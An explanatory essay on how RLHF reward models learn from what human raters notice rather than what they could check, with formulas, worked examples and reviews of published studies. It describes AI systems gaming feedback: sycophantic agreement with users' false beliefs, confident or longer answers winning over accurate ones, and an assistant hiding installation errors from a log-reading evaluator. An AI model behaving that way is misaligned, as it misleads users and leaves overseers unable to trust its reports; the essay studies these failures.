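# Reward models that follow what raters notice rather than what raters could check

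## How raters' choices become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Engineers then fit a second network to those picks, so that it can score any new answer, and train the language model to write answers that score well. The method suits jobs for which nobody can write down a scoring rule, such as giving a clear explanation or a tactful reply, because most people can still choose between two attempts. According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, one of the main reasons the method works is that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one.

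RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT at the end of 2022. It is now one part of post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after it has learned to predict text from the web. Much of the recent growth in post-training has been in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program instead of a person checks the answer to a maths or coding problem. No such program exists for most of what people ask chatbots. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 still went through a last stage that mixed verifiable rewards with rewards learned from preferences. Language models now produce many of the preference comparisons too, but according to Lambert the leading developers still treat human preference data as a competitive asset.

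### Collecting the choices

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) set the standard recipe. It describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. A model trained only on web text just continues the text it is given, so it may well follow a question about the capital of France with more questions about capitals. The recipe therefore begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to a set of prompts (about 13,000 in OpenAI's case) and the model learns to imitate them.

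Next, the fine-tuned model writes several answers to one prompt, and a person, called a rater, ranks them. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for the first step and also ranked the model's answers, four to nine at a time. Four answers make six pairs and nine make 36, so each of the 33,000 prompts yielded many comparisons. Raters don't have to be hired. Chat applications sometimes show a user two answers and ask which is better, and anyone can vote between two anonymous models on the public site Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used a dataset that takes its preferences from upvotes on StackExchange, a question-and-answer site. All these sources produce preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two answers and a label for the preferred answer.

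Suppose raters compare two answers to the prompt "In what year did Sweden switch to driving on the right?" One answer is "1967." The other has four paragraphs under a bold heading. It explains that Sweden's neighbours already drove on the right and that most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left. It contains no hedges, and it gives the year as 1963, when parliament voted for the change. Below it is a link to an encyclopedia page whose first sentence has the right date, 3 September 1967. A rater could open the link and read that sentence in perhaps twenty seconds, but suppose most raters don't, and choose the longer answer.

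The label records only that the longer answer won, not why. Some developers collect more detail, but little of it reaches the reward. Anthropic's early raters used an eight-point scale for how strongly they preferred an answer, and Lambert notes that the company still reduced it to a binary signal for training. OpenAI had raters mark whether an answer made facts up, but the formula it used to fit its reward model contains only the comparisons. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer only had to beat the alternatives on the screen, and sometimes every answer is wrong.

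### Fitting the reward model

A reward model is usually a language model in which engineers have replaced the last layer, so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer together. To connect those numbers with raters' choices, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

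Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, and r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x. σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), which turns any number into a probability. The gap between the two scores therefore equals the log-odds that a rater picks one answer over the other. If raters split evenly, the gap is zero. If three in four pick the long answer about Sweden, which has the wrong date, that answer scores higher by the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1.

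Fitting means adjusting the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

over all pairs, where y_w is the answer that won and y_l the one that lost. Only differences between scores appear. One could add any amount to the scores of all answers to a given prompt and every predicted choice would stay the same. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that such a shift leaves the best policy unchanged as well. OpenAI used this freedom to set the average score of its human-written demonstrations to zero.

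Two simplifications here matter for the Swedish example. The first is that the whole answer gets one score, so the useful background can outweigh the wrong year. The second is that the Bradley-Terry model treats all disagreement between raters as chance variation around a fixed gap. That disagreement can be substantial, since InstructGPT's training raters agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. If, over many pairs like the Swedish one, a quarter of raters open the link and choose "1967" while the rest don't open it and choose the long answer, the fitted gap is still 1.1 in favour of the long answer. The model treats the choices of the raters who checked as random variation.

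### Training the policy

The language model in training goes by the name of the policy. Developers start it from the fine-tuned model and keep a frozen copy of that model as the reference policy. They then look for the policy π that maximises

E(r(x, y)) − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))

The first term is the average score, over prompts x from a training set and answers y that the policy itself generates. The second is a penalty for departing from the reference policy π_ref. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the policy puts more weight on answers that the reference policy would rarely generate. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers include the penalty because the reward model was trained only on answers resembling those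 of the reference policy, and its scores become unreliable as answers differ more from these. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

This problem has an exact solution:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over every possible answer y, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Under the best policy, each answer's probability is therefore its probability under the reference policy, multiplied by exp(r(x, y)/β) and divided by Z(x). An answer that has zero probability under the reference policy still has zero probability under the best policy, however high its score.

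For two answers to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels, and the optimal policy's odds between them are the reference policy's odds multiplied by exp(gap/β). In the Swedish example, raters preferred the long wrong answer three to one, so the gap is log 3 and the factor is 3 to the power 1/β. Suppose the reference policy writes the short correct answer nine times as often as the long wrong one. With β at 0.5, the factor is 9, and the optimal policy writes the two equally often. With β at 0.25, the factor is 81, and the optimal policy writes the long wrong answer nine times as often as the short correct one.

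These numbers are invented, and actual training runs stop after a limited number of steps, so they show the direction of the effect but not its size. Published values of β are often much smaller (Singhal and colleagues used 0.04 as their standard setting), but β means little without the scale of the scores. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) that doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still lead to different policies.

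Z(x) can't be computed in practice because it sums over every possible text, so developers approach the optimum in other ways. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, samples answers and moves the policy in small steps towards those that score higher than another network, the critic, predicted. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the critic and compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, needs no separate reward model. It substitutes the optimum above into the Bradley-Terry formula, where Z(x) cancels, and fits the policy directly to the preference pairs. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from a fixed model and returns the one with the highest score, without training a policy.

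GRPO's appeal is mostly that it saves memory by doing without a critic, which is often as large as the policy, according to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025). DeepSeek introduced the method for mathematics and later used it for a general chat model, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes. The choice among these algorithms substantially affects compute requirements and stability, but it can't restore information that the preference labels lacked.

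### What a rater could check and what changes the choice

Which information the labels contain depends on what raters did before they chose, and four classes of information are worth keeping apart.

A rater cannot check some claims at all with the time and tools at hand. If the long answer also reported what the Swedish transport minister privately feared on the eve of the change, no link could confirm it. Time limits can also prevent raters from checking ordinary facts. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave raters three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of some 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Reading such a passage in full takes about 15 minutes, so most raters could not have caught an error that only a full reading would reveal.

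A fact is checkable if the rater could establish it under the actual conditions of the job. The year of the Swedish changeover is checkable because the page is one click away. In a programming task, Wen and colleagues gave raters ten minutes and an interface in which they could write and run their own tests. Raters could therefore have caught a program that failed on very large numbers, though raters in a pilot study tended to write two or three simple tests and leave such inputs out. What is checkable depends on the conditions, so a rater given an hour instead of three minutes could read the passage.

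Salient features are those a rater notices without effort, such as an answer's length, headings, confident tone, or agreement with an opinion the user has expressed. Lamparth and colleagues formally define attributes of this sort as functions that assign a number to a prompt and an answer, for example by counting tokens. The link under the long answer belongs to both classes, because a rater sees at a glance that there is a link but has to open it to learn what the page contains. Salient features need not mislead, and Singhal and colleagues allow that a longer answer may be longer because it is more informative.

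Acted-on information is information that changes a rater's choice. Suppose both answers about Sweden stayed the same, but the linked page were replaced with one that gives 1963. A rater who never opens the link would make the same choice either way, so the page's contents were available but not acted on. The reward model can't learn from a difference that never changes a label. If the long answer were instead shortened to "1963." and the original link kept, any raters who switched to "1967" would have been acting on the length or on the background it made room for.

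A rater's choice may not reflect what they checked or noticed. A rater may open the page, read the correct date and still prefer the long answer for its explanation. Another may favour long answers without being aware of it. Choices also depend on the instructions. When its aims conflicted, OpenAI prioritised helpfulness to the user during training, but asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same person with the same knowledge could reasonably choose differently under these two rules.

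Wen and colleagues draw a related distinction between three rewards. The oracle reward is what developers actually want, such as a correct answer, and establishing it usually takes experts with no time limit. The human reward is the judgment of individual raters under a time limit, and the training reward is the automatic substitute that developers derive from such judgments. The human reward can differ from the oracle reward because raters did not have time to find an error, or because they could have found it but did not look. The second case is the gap at issue here, between what a rater could check and what affects the rater's choice. More time, better tools or more expert raters would help with errors that were out of reach, but may do very little for the Swedish date, because the rater already had enough time and the right page and lacked only a reason to open it.

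## Why a fact no rater acts on does not change the policy

If raters' choices never depend on whether an answer gives the right year, the best-fitting reward can't depend on it either. Training then doesn't change the odds of a right answer relative to an otherwise identical wrong one. This follows from the Bradley-Terry formula and the formula for the optimal policy. The result is exact only under strong assumptions, some of which make a large difference.

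### From choices to scores to odds

Let s(y) be the salient features of an answer y. Suppose that, for any given prompt, raters' choices between two answers depend only on these features. The probability that raters prefer y₁ to y₂ is then a function of s(y₁) and s(y₂). It can be any function, so raters may like length a lot or a little, and only for some prompts.

Suppose two four-paragraph answers about the Swedish changeover look the same and sound equally sure, but one gives the year as 1963 and the other as 1967. Raters who judge by s alone have no basis for preferring either, so each answer wins half the time, assuming their order on the screen doesn't matter.

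Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what a reward model would learn from such choices with unlimited comparisons and no limit on the functions it can represent. The expected loss on a pair splits into two parts. One part is the entropy of the raters' choice, which is the same for every reward model. The other is the KL divergence between the actual choice probabilities and the predicted ones, and it is zero only if they match. So if some set of scores reproduces all the choice probabilities, the best-fitting reward does too, and

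r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = log( P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) / P(y₂ beats y₁ | x) )

For an even split, the right-hand side is log 1, which is zero. Two answers with equal s therefore get equal scores, and the reward as a whole has the form

r(x, y) = f(x, s(y)) + c(x)

The term c(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it has no effect on the policy, as Rafailov and colleagues proved.

Raters' real choices may not fit any set of scores exactly, but answers with the same salient features s still get the same score. Suppose the two answers in each pair are drawn independently from the reference policy. The loss on a pair is strictly convex in the score gap, so if a reward gave different scores to answers with the same s, replacing those scores with their average would lower the expected loss.

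With a gap of zero, the factor exp(gap/β) by which training multiplies the odds between two answers is 1, whatever β is. If the reference policy wrote the 1967 version twice as often as the 1963 version, the trained policy does too, and a weaker penalty doesn't change that. The same fact in another form is

π_opt(y | x) = π_opt(s | x) · π_ref(y | x, s)

Training changes how often the policy writes each outward kind of answer, but the share of correct answers within a kind stays the same as in the reference policy. The same result applies to DPO, which targets the same optimum. It also applies to best-of-n sampling if ties for the highest score are broken at random, because answers of the same kind get the same score.

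### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose that when the reference policy answers the Swedish question, 40% of its answers are short and give the right year, 10% are short and give the wrong year, 25% are long and right, and 25% are long and wrong. Overall, 65% of its answers are right, including 80% of the short ones but only 50% of the long ones.

Raters choose the longer answer 70% of the time and never check the year. The reward gap between long and short answers is therefore log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, while the gap between right and wrong answers of the same length is zero. With β at 0.5, the weight of each long answer rises by a factor of exp(0.85/0.5), or about 5.4, relative to short ones. The policy goes from writing long answers 50% of the time to 84%. The share of right answers falls to about 55% because long answers are still right only 50% of the time,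 while short ones are still right 80% of the time.

The penalty can keep the answer most raters prefer from becoming the more likely one. *KTO* (2024), a paper on another way of training models from feedback, gives the general condition. If a share p of raters prefers answer a to answer b, the optimal policy still gives b the higher probability when p^(1/β) · π_ref(a) < (1 − p)^(1/β) · π_ref(b). With β = 2, the short right answer would remain more likely than the long wrong one, even though 70% of raters prefer the long one.

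Now suppose that raters check the year one time in ten and choose the right answer when they do. If both answers are right or both are wrong, they choose by length as before. When a right and a wrong answer are equally long, the right one wins every time raters check and half the time otherwise, so it wins 55% of the time overall. The gap between right and wrong is log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Adding this to the gap for length gives the results below. Each percentage is rounded separately.

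| Answer | Reference policy | Nobody checks, β = 0.5 | Nobody checks, β = 0.1 | One in ten checks, β = 0.5 | One in ten checks, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, right | 40% | 12% | under 1% | 15% | under 1% |
| Short, wrong | 10% | 3% | under 1% | 2% | under 1% |
| Long, right | 25% | 42% | 50% | 50% | 88% |
| Long, wrong | 25% | 42% | 50% | 33% | 12% |
| All right answers | 65% | 55% | 50% | 64% | 88% |

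With β at 0.5, occasional checking brings the share of right answers back to about 64%, still slightly below its level before training. With β at 0.1, the share reaches about 88%, because stronger optimisation magnifies every difference in reward, including the small one that checking creates between right and wrong answers. If nobody checks, that difference is zero, and accuracy at β = 0.1 falls to 50% because the policy writes almost nothing but long answers. The claim that an unchecked fact never affects the policy is therefore exact only when no rater acts on the fact.

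However, a weak preference is harder to learn. If raters had no preference between two kinds of answer, the share choosing one kind in n comparisons would typically differ from 50% by about 0.5/√n. A 70% preference reaches twice that margin with 25 comparisons, while a 55% preference needs 400. A reward model fitted to too little data may therefore learn raters' preference for length but miss their weaker preference for correctness.

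Those comparisons also have to come from many different prompts, since raters judge only a few answers to each one. A reward model can easily learn a preference for length across prompts, because a long answer is long whatever its subject. It can learn the 55% preference for right answers as a general pattern only if it can distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Adding the two gaps is also an approximation. When a long wrong answer is compared with a short right one, the sum is 0.85 − 0.20, which predicts that the long answer wins 66% of the time. The raters in the example would choose it 63% of the time, since they go by length in nine cases out of ten and never choose it when they check. No single set of scores reproduces all of these raters' choices, because a mixture of two Bradley-Terry models generally isn't a Bradley-Terry model. The error here is small, but it would grow if raters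 checked more often.

### When accuracy can change without checking

Accuracy can rise or fall even when no rater checks it, because right answers may tend to look different from wrong ones. In the example, it fell from 65% to 55% because the reference policy's long answers were wrong more often than its short ones. If the long answers had been right 80% of the time and the short ones 50%, the same preference for length would have raised accuracy from 65% to about 75%.

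Shapira and colleagues give an exact formula for such changes. Let g(x, y) be 1 if an answer has some property and 0 if it doesn't. The change in how often the property occurs is

E_opt(g) − E_ref(g) = Cov_ref( g, exp(r/β) ) / Z(x)

where Cov_ref is the covariance over the reference policy's answers. (They write β for what is 1/β here.) If g marks right answers, the covariance in the example with β at 0.5 is −0.33 and Z is 3.22, so accuracy falls by about 10 percentage points.

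A rater who likes links without opening them may still push the policy towards right answers, if the reference policy's answers with links are right more often than the rest. The gain in accuracy is limited, because at best the policy can write only the kind of answer that was most often right to begin with. The algebra also covers only the exact optimum. An actual training run adjusts one network for all prompts at once, and the policy could learn to attach links to answers that it would previously have given without one.

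Accuracy can also improve because the language model underlying the reward model was probably trained on some text about the Swedish changeover. Suppose raters penalize wrong dates only when the mistake is obvious, such as a claim that Sweden changed sides in 1667. A reward model that already encodes the correct date could fit those labels by learning to penalize wrong dates in general. It could then score 1963 below 1967, even though no rater ever distinguished between them.

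The derivation excludes this by assuming unlimited comparisons. If enough raters had compared the 1963 and 1967 versions and split evenly, their labels would push the gap back to zero. With limited data, the reward model has to generalise to pairs that nobody compared, and its prior knowledge affects how. It could just as well learn that answers that sound like an encyclopedia are good. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) mentions a deliberate version of the helpful case, in which developers show people only behaviour that they can evaluate correctly and rely on the learned reward to generalise to harder cases.

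### Raters who see only part of what happened

The closest formal work on missing information concerns raters who could not see it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an AI system that takes a series of actions while a human evaluator sees only some trace of them, such as a log file. The evaluator forms a belief about what probably happened and prefers the trace with the higher expected value under that belief. These choices are noisy, following the Bradley-Terry model. Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything.

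If comparisons are unlimited and each course of events always leaves the same trace, RLHF learns the value that the evaluator expects after seeing the trace. The best policy under this reward makes its behaviour look as good as possible to the evaluator. Two courses of events with the same trace get the same score, just as two answers with equal s do. When the log shows nothing, the score depends on what the evaluator thinks that means.

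Lang and colleagues describe the resulting errors with two quantities. The overestimation error is the average amount by which behaviour looks better than it is, counting cases where it looks worse as zero. The underestimation error is the same thing in the other direction. They define two failures relative to a policy that is truly optimal:

- Deceptive inflation occurs when the learned policy has a higher overestimation error and also looks better to the evaluator.
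- Overjustification occurs when the learned policy has a lower underestimation error but is worth less in truth. The policy gives up real value to make its good work visible.

They prove that a policy that looks optimal but is not must show at least one of these failures, compared with one that is optimal but does not look it. Apparent value minus true value equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. Moving from the truly optimal policy to the one that looks best raises apparent value and lowers true value, which increases this difference, so the overestimation error must rise, the underestimation error must fall, or both must happen.

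In their main example, an assistant installs drivers for a graphics card and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on such cards. The evaluator sees only the log. The assistant can run the CUDA installation normally, so that a failure appears in the log, or with an option that discards error messages. Installing the drivers earns 1 point, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, a failed one subtracts 5, and hiding a failure subtracts a further r points. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator thinks that the assistant either never tried to install it or hid a failure. The evaluator's suspicion is the probability they give to a hidden failure.

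Suppose, with values made up to fit the paper's formulas, that the installation works half the time, r is 5 and the suspicion is 25%. An open attempt is then worth 3.5 points on average, and an attempt with errors hidden is worth 1. But after a failure, the evaluator scores an open log at −4 and a silent one at −1.5, because it thinks the assistant probably just stopped after the drivers. The policy that hides errors therefore appears to average 4.75 points, so RLHF selects it. In general, where trying is worthwhile, RLHF selects hiding if the suspicion is below 5/(5 + r), which is one half here.

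More suspicion doesn't always help. If the installation works only one time in five, the assistant should stop after the drivers, which is worth 1 point, because trying openly is worth −1. But an evaluator with a suspicion of 75% suspects a hidden failure when the log is silent, so stopping appears to be worth −6.5. RLHF then selects the open attempt, which is overjustification. In another example, the assistant is installing a Python package and can print a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. The assistant prints the log anyway if the evaluator is distrustful, but skips the installation if the evaluator is trusting enough, because silence already looks like success.

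Lang and colleagues also ask whether the learning algorithm could correct for the evaluator's limited view if it knew exactly what the evaluator believes. In four simulated settings, standard RLHF never found the best policy. A version with the correct beliefs built in found it in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. The correction can't always work, because some different rewards predict exactly the same choices. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages, so no number of comparisons can separate the values of those two cases. They write that without further assumptions or inductive biases (tendencies to generalise in one way rather than another), no algorithm can identify the true reward among those that fit the feedback. This is the closest support in this literature for treating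 a reward model's prior knowledge as an exception, though it also implies that the knowledge must be of the right kind.

Applying these examples to the Swedish answer is an inference, because the evaluator in them could not see the missing information, while a rater could have opened the link on the screen. This difference doesn't affect the math if raters never open links, because the trace can be defined as whatever the rater took in. A rater who assumes that the page supports the date will then reward an answer for appearing to be supported. Raters who open the link one time in ten fit less well, because the theorem on the two failures assumes that the same answer always gives a rater the same information.

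Lang and Forré's model comes somewhat closer. In it, an evaluator may have the complete record of what a system did and still be wrong about its features, as when the record is an attempted mathematical proof that the evaluator isn't competent to judge. They propose interpreting feedback as a judgment of what the evaluator believed had happened. In an early robotics experiment, people watching a video approved of a robot hand that seemed to hold a ball but was only in front of it. A learner that knew of the mistake could conclude that they valued grasping. This still describes a limit on what people are able to judge. Neither model includes a decision about whether to look, so neither can show how instructions, pay or an answer's confident tone would affect that decision.

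### When the right answer has to contradict the user

Raters readily notice whether an answer agrees with the user, and for some prompts every answer that agrees is wrong. If a user wrongly writes that Sweden surely changed sides in 1963, a correct answer has to disagree. A preference for agreement then becomes a preference for errors. Shapira and colleagues analyse this case, which they call sycophancy, and ask when training makes it worse.

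Each possible answer to a prompt containing a false belief either endorses the belief or doesn't. The covariance formula implies that optimisation increases agreement exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher among the agreeing answers than among the others. The size of the change also depends on how uncertain the reference policy was about whether to agree. If it hardly ever agreed with the false belief, training has little agreement to amplify. Under weak optimisation, where β is large, agreement increases if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than the others.

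To connect this with raters, they define a mixed-pair bias statistic. Draw one agreeing answer y₁ and one correcting answer y₀ from the reference policy, take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one, and average over many such pairs:

B(x) = E[ log( P(y₁ beats y₀ | x) / P(y₀ beats y₁ | x) ) ]

If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters' choices correctly, B equals the difference in average reward between the two groups. So when B is positive, weak optimisation will make the policy agree with the false belief more often.

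Training can initially make agreement less common even when raters usually prefer it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that nine in ten agreeing answers each beat any correcting answer 60% of the time, while the remaining tenth are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time. Raters choose the agreeing answer in 54% of mixed pairs, but B is about −0.09 because the rare heavy defeats outweigh the many narrow wins in log-odds. Weak optimisation therefore makes agreement very slightly less common. With β at 1, however, the policy has largely dropped the fawning answers, and if it started out agreeing half the time, it now agrees 57% of the time. The sign of B therefore indicates whether agreement rises or falls at the start of training, but not necessarily whether it ends up higher or lower. Shapira and colleagues give an example of the opposite reversal, in which a few correcting answers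 with very high scores reverse an early drift towards agreement.

B can also give the wrong sign if raters' choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, as with the raters who check one time in ten. Shapira and colleagues construct a set of four answers for which B is positive but the fitted reward favours correction. They also prove that B gives the right sign if it is large compared with the average error of the fitted choice probabilities.

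They first tested three public reward models, each trained on human comparisons. For each of a set of factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that gave the facts, then scored them with each model. For roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Best-of-n sampling with one of these rewards made agreement more common on the prompts where that reward favoured it and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

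This is good evidence that the tilt of a reward predicts which way optimisation pushes a policy. It is weaker evidence about raters, because the experiments collected no choices from people and so did not measure B. One set of answers came from an instruction to support the user and the other from an instruction to be accurate, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for length or sentiment. Some of the apparent preference for agreement may therefore be a preference for an encouraging tone. The reward models were also small, with at most 7 billion parameters.

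On the remaining 60–70% of prompts, the rewards mostly favoured correction. Either raters had acted on the facts often enough for the reward models to learn from it, or the reward models' prior knowledge supplied what the ratings didn't. The experiments can't separate these explanations.

Raters might favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. A rater who believes the year was 1963 has little reason to open the link. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is therefore worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as happens when chat applications ask their own users to choose between answers.

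They also derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. For each prompt, it subtracts the same amount from the score of every agreeing answer. That amount is β times the log of the ratio of the average exp(r/β) for agreeing answers to the average for other answers, or zero if the result is negative. Developers would need a detector that recognises both that the user's belief is false and that the answer endorses it. An answer can endorse a belief just by which facts it mentions, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its mistakes.

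## Experiments on what human raters react to

The worked example assumed that raters check the year one time in ten and otherwise go by length. Researchers study how often people really check, and what sways them when they don't, by asking them to judge different versions of an answer. If the researchers assign the versions at random, a consistent difference in the judgements comes from whatever they changed. They often change more than they intend, because it is hard to make an answer longer or more confident without also changing its content. None of the researchers discussed here trained a model on the judgements they collected, so their results concern only how people judge answers.

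### Errors that lower a score

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, asked which errors a single overall score reflects. They used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of these texts, and the rest were reference texts from the datasets. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten kinds of error, including refusing a reasonable request, repetition, factual mistakes, and inconsistency (misreporting something in the prompt). Other crowdworkers scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The two groups produced 4,440 annotations, including quality checks.

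Hosking and colleagues then predicted the overall scores from the marked errors, using a Lasso regression (a linear model with a penalty that shrinks coefficients and sets weak ones to zero). Each weight estimates how far the score falls when that error is present. Refusal had the largest weight. Factual mistakes and inconsistency also lowered scores, but by much less. Four kinds of error had zero weight, though they occurred in under 1% of the texts, so the regression had few examples of them.

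Other crowdworkers had spotted the errors in this regression, so the low weight on factual mistakes doesn't come only from errors that take an expert to find. Some of it may come from unreliable marking. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, crowdworkers reached 0.94 for refusal but only 0.64 for factual mistakes, and random mistakes in marking an error shrink its weight towards zero. Hosking and colleagues attribute the difference to effort, since anyone can recognise a refusal, while a factual error takes work to check. The instructions may also have contributed to the low weight, because they asked people giving overall scores to imagine being the user and say how happy they would be with each answer, and did not mention checking facts.

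Inattention is a poor explanation for raters' mistakes. Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired an answer with one that the same model had written for a different prompt, and crowdworkers rated the misplaced answer lower over 97% of the time, so they were reading at least closely enough to notice an obvious mismatch. But they also marked the misplaced answers as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither property depends on the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an early impression of an answer and let it influence their other judgements. If so, an answer that makes a good first impression may also seem more accurate than it is.

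The crowdworkers who marked errors also gave overall scores, and their scores followed the errors more closely than the scores of people who had never seen the list. Hosking and colleagues attribute this to priming, where being asked about an error makes people give it more weight. The fit would be somewhat closer anyway, because the same person marked the errors and gave the score.

### Confident tone

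In their second study, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of answers by giving the model instructions that the raters could not see. One was to respond in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", another was to be authoritative and persuasive, and two more were to use simple or complex language. The study covered 1,500 answers and 7,200 annotations, again including quality checks. Since a change of tone might also change how many errors an answer contained, the three researchers marked 300 answers for each kind of error themselves. They left refusals out of the main comparison because the cautious instruction had raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%.

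The table gives the percentage of answers that each group marked as containing an error.

| Instruction on tone | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistencies, crowdworkers | Inconsistencies, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The researchers found factual errors about twice as often in authoritative answers as in cautious ones, but the crowdworkers marked errors less than a third as often in the authoritative answers as in the cautious ones. Judged by the crowdworkers' marks, the less accurate tone would have looked more accurate.

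The exact sizes are uncertain. If the 300 answers were spread evenly over the five conditions, each had about 60, so each of the researchers' rates for factual errors is based on between 6 and 15 wrong answers. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and they admit that their marks are not strictly unbiased. The crowdworkers' figures probably understate what individuals noticed, because Hosking and colleagues took the most common verdict among four people, so an error that only one of them caught would not be counted. A reward model trained on individual choices could still learn from that one person.

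Hosking and colleagues told the crowdworkers to check facts using Wikipedia or Google but did not record whether anyone opened a search page. The crowdworkers earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, and their median pay came to more than £13 an hour, which implies that they spent less than three minutes on a typical pair. In that time they had to look for seven kinds of error in both answers. The figures for inconsistency are stronger evidence that they missed errors they could have found, because finding these errors required no search. A rater could catch a summary that misreported a news article by comparing it with the article on the screen. The crowdworkers marked inconsistencies in 2.6% of the authoritative answers, while the researchers found them in 19.3%.

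Complex language had no significant effect on how many factual errors the crowdworkers marked, although the researchers found somewhat fewer errors in complex answers than in simple ones.

People also gave higher overall scores to answers that others had rated as more assertive. The correlation was 0.68, against 0.53 for complexity, but it doesn't establish which causes which, because the assertiveness raters were asked "How assertive and persuasive is the response?" and a good answer is likely to be persuasive. Comparing the instructions given to the model provides better evidence of cause. Answers scored slightly above the baseline when the model was told to be authoritative and lowest when it was told to be cautious. But some cautious answers deserved their low scores. When a user asked how to make sloe gin, the model wrote that it didn't know much about the subject and described how to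 make ordinary gin instead. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. The experiment therefore measures the effect of telling a model to write confidently, including the resulting changes in content and length.

Hosking and colleagues also offer what they call preliminary evidence about training. At the same quality score, raters found answers from Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, more assertive than answers from Command. This is weak evidence about RLHF itself, because the two models differ in many other ways and Command's training had also used preference scores. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere, which makes Command.

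In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied a model's explanation while keeping its answer fixed. The model answered a multiple-choice or trivia question, then explained its answer in nine ways, combining low, medium or high stated confidence with three lengths. 179 people read these explanations and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Their estimates varied with both the stated confidence and the length. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not come with greater accuracy.

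Steyvers and colleagues also tested wording that matched the model's internal confidence, meaning the probability the model assigns to its answer. People became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when uncertain answers came with uncertain language. Reacting to tone is therefore reasonable if the tone carries information, but it becomes a problem when a model sounds equally sure of everything or when training rewards it for sounding sure. Most of the participants probably lacked the expertise to judge the multiple-choice answers on their merits, so the experiment shows what people rely on when they can't easily check. It is weaker evidence about people who could check but don't.

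Other differences in tone may not matter. *Mind the Style* (2026) compared a friendly chatbot with a direct one and found no significant difference in how natural or helpful people thought each was, or in how much they preferred it. Preference ratings averaged 3.79 for the friendly version and 3.94 for the direct one (p = 0.43). Different people rated the two versions, so nobody chose between them side by side as raters do in RLHF. Friendliness also gives a reader less reason than confidence does to think an answer is correct.

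### Length

In Hosking and colleagues' data, people gave higher scores to longer answers until the answers became repetitive, but this was only a correlation. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed the length of answers that people had already judged.

The raters were 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience, and they judged legal work such as client emails, research summaries and draft clauses. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote each piece at one of three quality levels, under instructions to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in depth, precision, completeness, reasoning, judgment and nuance. When lawyers compared two pieces, they preferred the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time. But the higher-level piece was also longer in 99.3% of these comparisons, so the lawyers could have been responding to quality or to length.

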